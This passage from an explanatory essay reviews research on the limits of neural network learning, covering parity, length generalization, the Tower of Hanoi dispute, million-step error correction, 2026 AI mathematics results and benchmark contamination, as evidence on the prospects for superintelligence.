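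Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied training experimentally, using a task built from small images that each contained a line sloping up or down. The network received k images at once and had to compute the parity of their slopes. When it was given only the final answer, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 updates. When it was also given the slope of each image, it succeeded within 2,500 updates. The researchers also found that, without the slopes, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training became extremely small at three images.

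Researchers could apply the same test to tasks such as proofs or computer programs, varying how many consecutive steps the training data leave out. If the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the number of missing steps, the task resembles parity, and progress depends on someone supplying those steps. If the amount grows slowly, the network can learn the missing steps without being shown them.

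Partial knowledge probably helps with most natural tasks, unlike parity. A model that knows only which words are common predicts text better than chance, and grammar, facts and reasoning each improve the prediction further. The Alignment Forum post suggests that a learnable skill must combine simpler pieces, each of which reduces the error and which training can find without extraordinary luck. Nobody has proved this in general, but it fits the failure on parity and the success on language.

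Superintelligence would require such a path to continue beyond what people can do, and whether it does is an open question. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers, so a model can earn rewards for solutions that no person has written. Where answers are hard to check, a model might need to get many steps right before anyone could tell that it was making progress. The same lack of feedback keeps gradient descent from learning parity.

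## Whether learned behaviour holds beyond the training examples

A network that answers every training example correctly may still be wrong on other inputs. Statistical theory gives useful guarantees only if the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The unsolved problems that people would give a superintelligence usually differ from its training data in some systematic way, so these guarantees would not cover them.

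Length is the easiest difference between training and test examples to study. The rules of addition are the same for 400 digits as for 40, so researchers can train a network on short inputs, test it on long ones and always know the right answer. Success on such a test is called length generalization.

### Trained on 40 symbols, tested on 500

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of at most 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks tasks by the memory needed by the simplest machine that can do them. A finite automaton can do the tasks at the lowest level. Tasks at the next level also need a stack, and the hardest in this experiment need a tape of limited length.

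A network's score was the percentage of output symbols it got right on the longer strings in its best of ten training runs. Guessing scores about 20% on the sorting task below and 50% on the others. An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra controls over what it keeps in its state.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
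| Parity of the number of 1s | finite automaton | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | stack | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicating a string | tape | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Binary addition | tape | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | tape | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
| Sorting | tape | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

Recurrent networks and transformers are both Turing-complete in theory, yet neither learned to reverse or duplicate long strings. Delétang and colleagues conclude that gradient-based training can "practically render the model non-universal". A simpler explanation for the plain recurrent network is that, at fixed precision, it is only a finite automaton. This fits its results, since it succeeded on every task at the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy and on no others.

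The transformer's failure on parity is harder to explain, because an automaton with two states can do the task and theorists have constructed transformers that do it too. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. In the transformer's first layer, inputs of length 50 produced much the same activity as inputs of length 40, but inputs of length 150 produced completely different activity. The later layers therefore received numbers unlike any in training.

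Some of the successful networks had clearly learned a general procedure. On arithmetic with brackets, the network with a stack pushed its running result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed, as a programmer would, although its designers had supplied the stack.

The transformers in the main experiment also had to answer without writing intermediate steps, so their scores are a poor guide to how well language models perform when they reason at length. Delétang and colleagues point out that a failure shows only that the training did not find suitable weights.

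### Which rules transformers extend

Transformers do extend some rules to longer inputs, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of which ones. The theory relies on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. For example, a C-RASP program can decide whether a string of any length has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the totals, but no C-RASP program can compute parity.

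The theory imagines an ideal learner. For each length n, it considers transformers that can read up to n tokens and that match the target function on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that is almost as simple as possible, where simplicity means few layers, low precision and small weights. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is also right on inputs of up to n tokens. The proof runs roughly as follows:

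1. The program corresponds to one algorithm that is right at every length, so the learner never needs to choose anything much more complicated than that algorithm.
2. There are only finitely many different algorithms at or below that level of complexity.
3. Each wrong algorithm among them makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs reach that length, the learner rejects it.
4. After the learner has rejected the last wrong algorithm, every remaining choice is right at all lengths.

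A transformer can copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice by locating its most recently written symbol in the original and writing the symbol that follows. This method fails for the string ABAC, because B follows one A and C follows the other. Huang and colleagues prove that no transformer of the kind their theorem covers can copy arbitrary strings of every length. In such a transformer, the amount of information about the first half of a text that is available in the second half grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but copying requires all the information in the first half.

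Researchers tested the theory that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a C-RASP program can solve the task. They used 17 simple languages that finite automata can recognise, training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol, ignoring any e's, is b. Recognising these strings is trivial for a person, but it requires finding the most recent relevant symbol, just as a programmer finds a variable's current value by looking for its most recent assignment.

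The theorem assumes that the learner matches the target on all short inputs, but it does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds that depend on both the number of training examples and their length. Its subtitle states that a few long strings can work better than many short ones. For example, suppose a rule gives a different answer when a string contains at least 30 ones. A random 30-bit string has about a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting this condition, whereas more than half of all 60-bit strings meet it. A thousand random 60-bit strings would therefore reveal the exception, while a million random 30-bit strings almost certainly would not.

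In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran a broader test in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, comparing the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers. To measure length generalization, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested up to size 256, using three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five training runs for each combination. C-RASP correctly predicted success or failure on 13 of 16 tasks. The circuit class TC⁰, an upper limit on what one pass through a transformer can compute, gave correct predictions on only 8, because it includes many tasks that the networks did not learn.

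Plain C-RASP predicts failure on a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and the symbol that came after it, but 5 of the 27 designs generalized. Huang and colleagues' version, in which programs can also refer to neighbouring positions, covers some forms of this task.

The same experiments show that learning depends heavily on details that no theory yet explains. A C-RASP program can match brackets of one type to unlimited depth by counting them. Only one of the 27 designs learned to do this up to size 256, and only in one of its five runs. That design had no position encoding, but other tasks needed other encodings. On parity, the networks failed to learn even the training data, so their generalization could not be tested. Their training accuracy was between 50% and 59% on 8-bit inputs, of which there are only 256.

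Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models. Without written reasoning, none could reliably tell whether a long list had more 1s than 0s, although the small transformers had learned this task and extended it to longer lists. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. A theory of what a model can compute in a single pass is therefore a poor predictor of what it can do with reasoning.

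### Chains of thought that stay correct when they get longer

Chain of thought makes transformers Turing-complete, but longer problems need longer chains, so the model must produce chains unlike those in its training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, any yes-or-no problem with a chain of thought that C-RASP can express is in TC⁰, the class that already limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass. So the theory guarantees length generalization only for problems in that class. For problems outside it, generalization must fail at some ratio of test length to training length, although it may still work on problems modestly longer than those in training.

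A model that imitates a Turing machine has to find the right square in its own notes and then the latest entry for that square. Both become unreliable as the notes grow. Kraus and colleagues solve the addressing problem with signposts, which are special tokens that give every square a unique name. To avoid searching for the latest entry, the model records changes instead of values. Suppose the notes for a square that started at 0 contain these three entries, in any order:

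0→1, 1→0, 0→1

If a tape square has changed from 0 to 1 once more than from 1 to 0, it now holds 1. The model can therefore find the square's value by counting, which transformers extend well to longer inputs. With signposts and a record of changes, the ideal learner can imitate any Turing machine on longer inputs than it was trained on, using a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. The theorem requires unlimited signposts, but a real model with a window of N tokens needs only about N/2.

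Kraus and colleagues tested this on transformers with 25 million parameters. On parity, recording changes kept accuracy high up to twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. In tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. Three open language models with no special training were also better at giving a variable's final value when comments in the program recorded its old and new values at each assignment.

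These gains depend on someone knowing what the "squares" of a problem are, which is clear for a computer program but not for a legal argument or a research plan. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku models avoided the length problem in another way, by using summaries to keep each stretch of reasoning about as long as those in training. Brösamle and Eckstein call this constant-space generalization and describe it as significantly simpler than true length generalization.

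### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, an argument about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, brought these questions to a much wider audience. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, which is 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

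In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon solved nothing. As the puzzles neared the size where the models failed completely, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

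Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected to the design of the experiments:

- Listing the moves takes about ten tokens per move, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write. Some models said that they were stopping to avoid a long answer.
- One of the other puzzles asked for six or more pairs of people to cross a river in a boat that holds three. This is impossible, and the graders had counted every answer as a failure.
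- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had run only a few trials.

The objection about the boat was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the output limit cannot explain the collapse, because the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because their estimates of how much they can write are wrong. The revised paper reports that many answers contain an illegal move long before they end. With eight disks, the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255.

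A constant rate of random errors does not explain these results either. If the first error comes after 40 moves on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and a model should solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. So the chance of a wrong move must rise with the size of the puzzle, even though choosing each move is no harder. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 always picked its most probable token, which removes random variation, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

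Both sides were partly right. The models had learned the general rule, since they could write it as a program, but they could not carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves. In a practical system, writing the program may matter more, because a computer can run it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide the weakness they wanted to measure. That weakness matters in long tasks that nobody can reduce to a program.

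### A million moves without an error

Even a very low error rate makes a long enough procedure likely to fail if nothing corrects the errors. With 99.9% accuracy per step and independent errors, a system completes 1,000 steps correctly 37% of the time. The number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing correctly is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, or 690 steps here. Halving the error rate doubles that number, so a small improvement in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

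*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER uses separate language model calls for each move. Each call receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position, so no long history builds up that can cause errors. MAKER discards answers with warning signs, such as a broken format, and keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by a set margin of k votes.

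Suppose each call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For an accuracy of 99% per call, this gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance that the wrong move wins | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | less than 10⁻⁴⁶ |
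| 3 | about 1 in a million | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about four calls per move on average. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error about a hundred times rarer, so the number of calls per move grows slowly even for very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

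Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a model is right 40% of the time in some position and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a four-vote lead reduces its accuracy there to 16%. Isolating each step is also risky, because a call that receives only the current position cannot detect an earlier mistake. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, calls this the no-recovery bottleneck.

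MAKER shows that compounding errors need not stop language models after a few hundred steps. The result is much weaker evidence of intelligence, since a short program can do the same task. Meyerson and colleagues studied only the execution of a procedure, and they decided in advance what counted as a step. They describe finding good steps automatically as an open question, and finding them is most of the work in solving a problem that nobody has solved before.

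### What frontier systems did in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were finding such steps in mathematics. A famous open question about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in finite time. In November 2026, with heavy help from AI, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the equations allow this with no outside force. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), along with a similar result for the related Euler equations. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

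People guided that work, so it does not show how far an AI system would have got alone. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence on this point, because Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input. The training data could not have contained either finished proof.

Results like these bear on superintelligence more directly than the universality theorems do, because the theorems would hold even if every trained network failed every test of generalisation. A system that solves an open problem shows that suitable weights exist, that they fit on real computers, that training found them, and that they work on a problem whose answer was not in the data. It shows this only for that problem, whereas the theorems cover every continuous or computable function.

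An unreliable system can still produce a new proof. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A proof checker can reject the failed attempts, so they do no harm, whereas a mistake in a long procedure without checks spoils the whole result. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's earlier proof for fluids with an outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

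The evaluation group METR measures reliability more directly by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person needs. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

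A success rate of one half is too low for many uses. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Real failures are probably less regular, since a model can find and fix some of its own mistakes. Still, the doubling of the horizon is strong evidence against the kind of fixed limit that the Hanoi results seemed to suggest.

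### The objection that benchmarks are contaminated

Landgrebe and Smith also argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that high test scores are weak evidence of a language model's ability. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers, so a high score may reflect memory. They add that a fixed test measures performance only on problems like those in the test, and that developers who aim for a high score will make the score a worse measure of the ability being tested.

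SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in public software. Leading models scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that people had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting this score in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models at first scored only about 23%.

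Memorised solutions raise the score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that contamination accounts for only part of the drop, because SWE-bench Pro also contains longer and harder problems. They also accept that a flawed test does not show that an ability is absent, and that models continue to improve on tests designed to resist contamination.

They make the bolder prediction that machines will fail tests whose problems developers keep out of the training data and continually replace, and they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as evidence that this is already obvious. The paper's Tower of Hanoi results are poor evidence for this, because the puzzle and its solution are widely available online. The models failed to carry out a familiar procedure at length, which has little to do with whether they can solve new problems.

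New proofs are the kind of test that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. An open problem has no known solution that could leak, there are always more open problems to use, and confident writing does not help a proof pass a proof checker. A critic could still argue that the proofs recombine known methods, as most proofs by people do. Leaks of unpublished ideas are a more serious worry. Live Science reports that Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his team's unpublished work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if he is right, a hint about the method is much less than a complete proof.

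This answer works for mathematics because the rules never change and a checker can settle every case. Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with human affairs, where conditions keep shifting. A theorem about fluids does not show that a machine can run a company or judge a political crisis. Their argument that no machine could do these things has the weaknesses described earlier, but the success of AI in mathematics does not refute it.

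### Judgement without a quick check

The evidence is weaker for work in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the result is only slight evidence that the model had any relevant skill. Newer models did no better than chance when Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026).

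These models came out in the same months that AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics. Success at finding proofs therefore does not guarantee good judgement about which research is worth doing. However, the test is small and covers only one field. Its labels are experts' opinions, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. Finding out would require carrying out both proposals in each pair.

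Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, although they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. METR reports progress on tasks that are hard to score too, but this progress is hard to measure.

The ability to check results explains much of the difference. A quick check allows rewards during training and lets a system make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Without a check, a system that produces one excellent plan and 999 poor ones also has to identify the excellent one, and voting will select the most common plan, which may not be the best.

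Nobody yet knows how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to problems without checkable answers. There is some reason to expect that they do, because a system that finds long proofs must already make many choices without immediate feedback. A proof checker can verify whether a proof is correct, but it cannot identify which approach is promising or which intermediate result is worth proving. If the skill of making such choices is general, training on mathematics and programming could eventually improve judgement in science and politics too. Otherwise, models will need feedback from each field, which can take years to arrive for a research programme or an economic policy.
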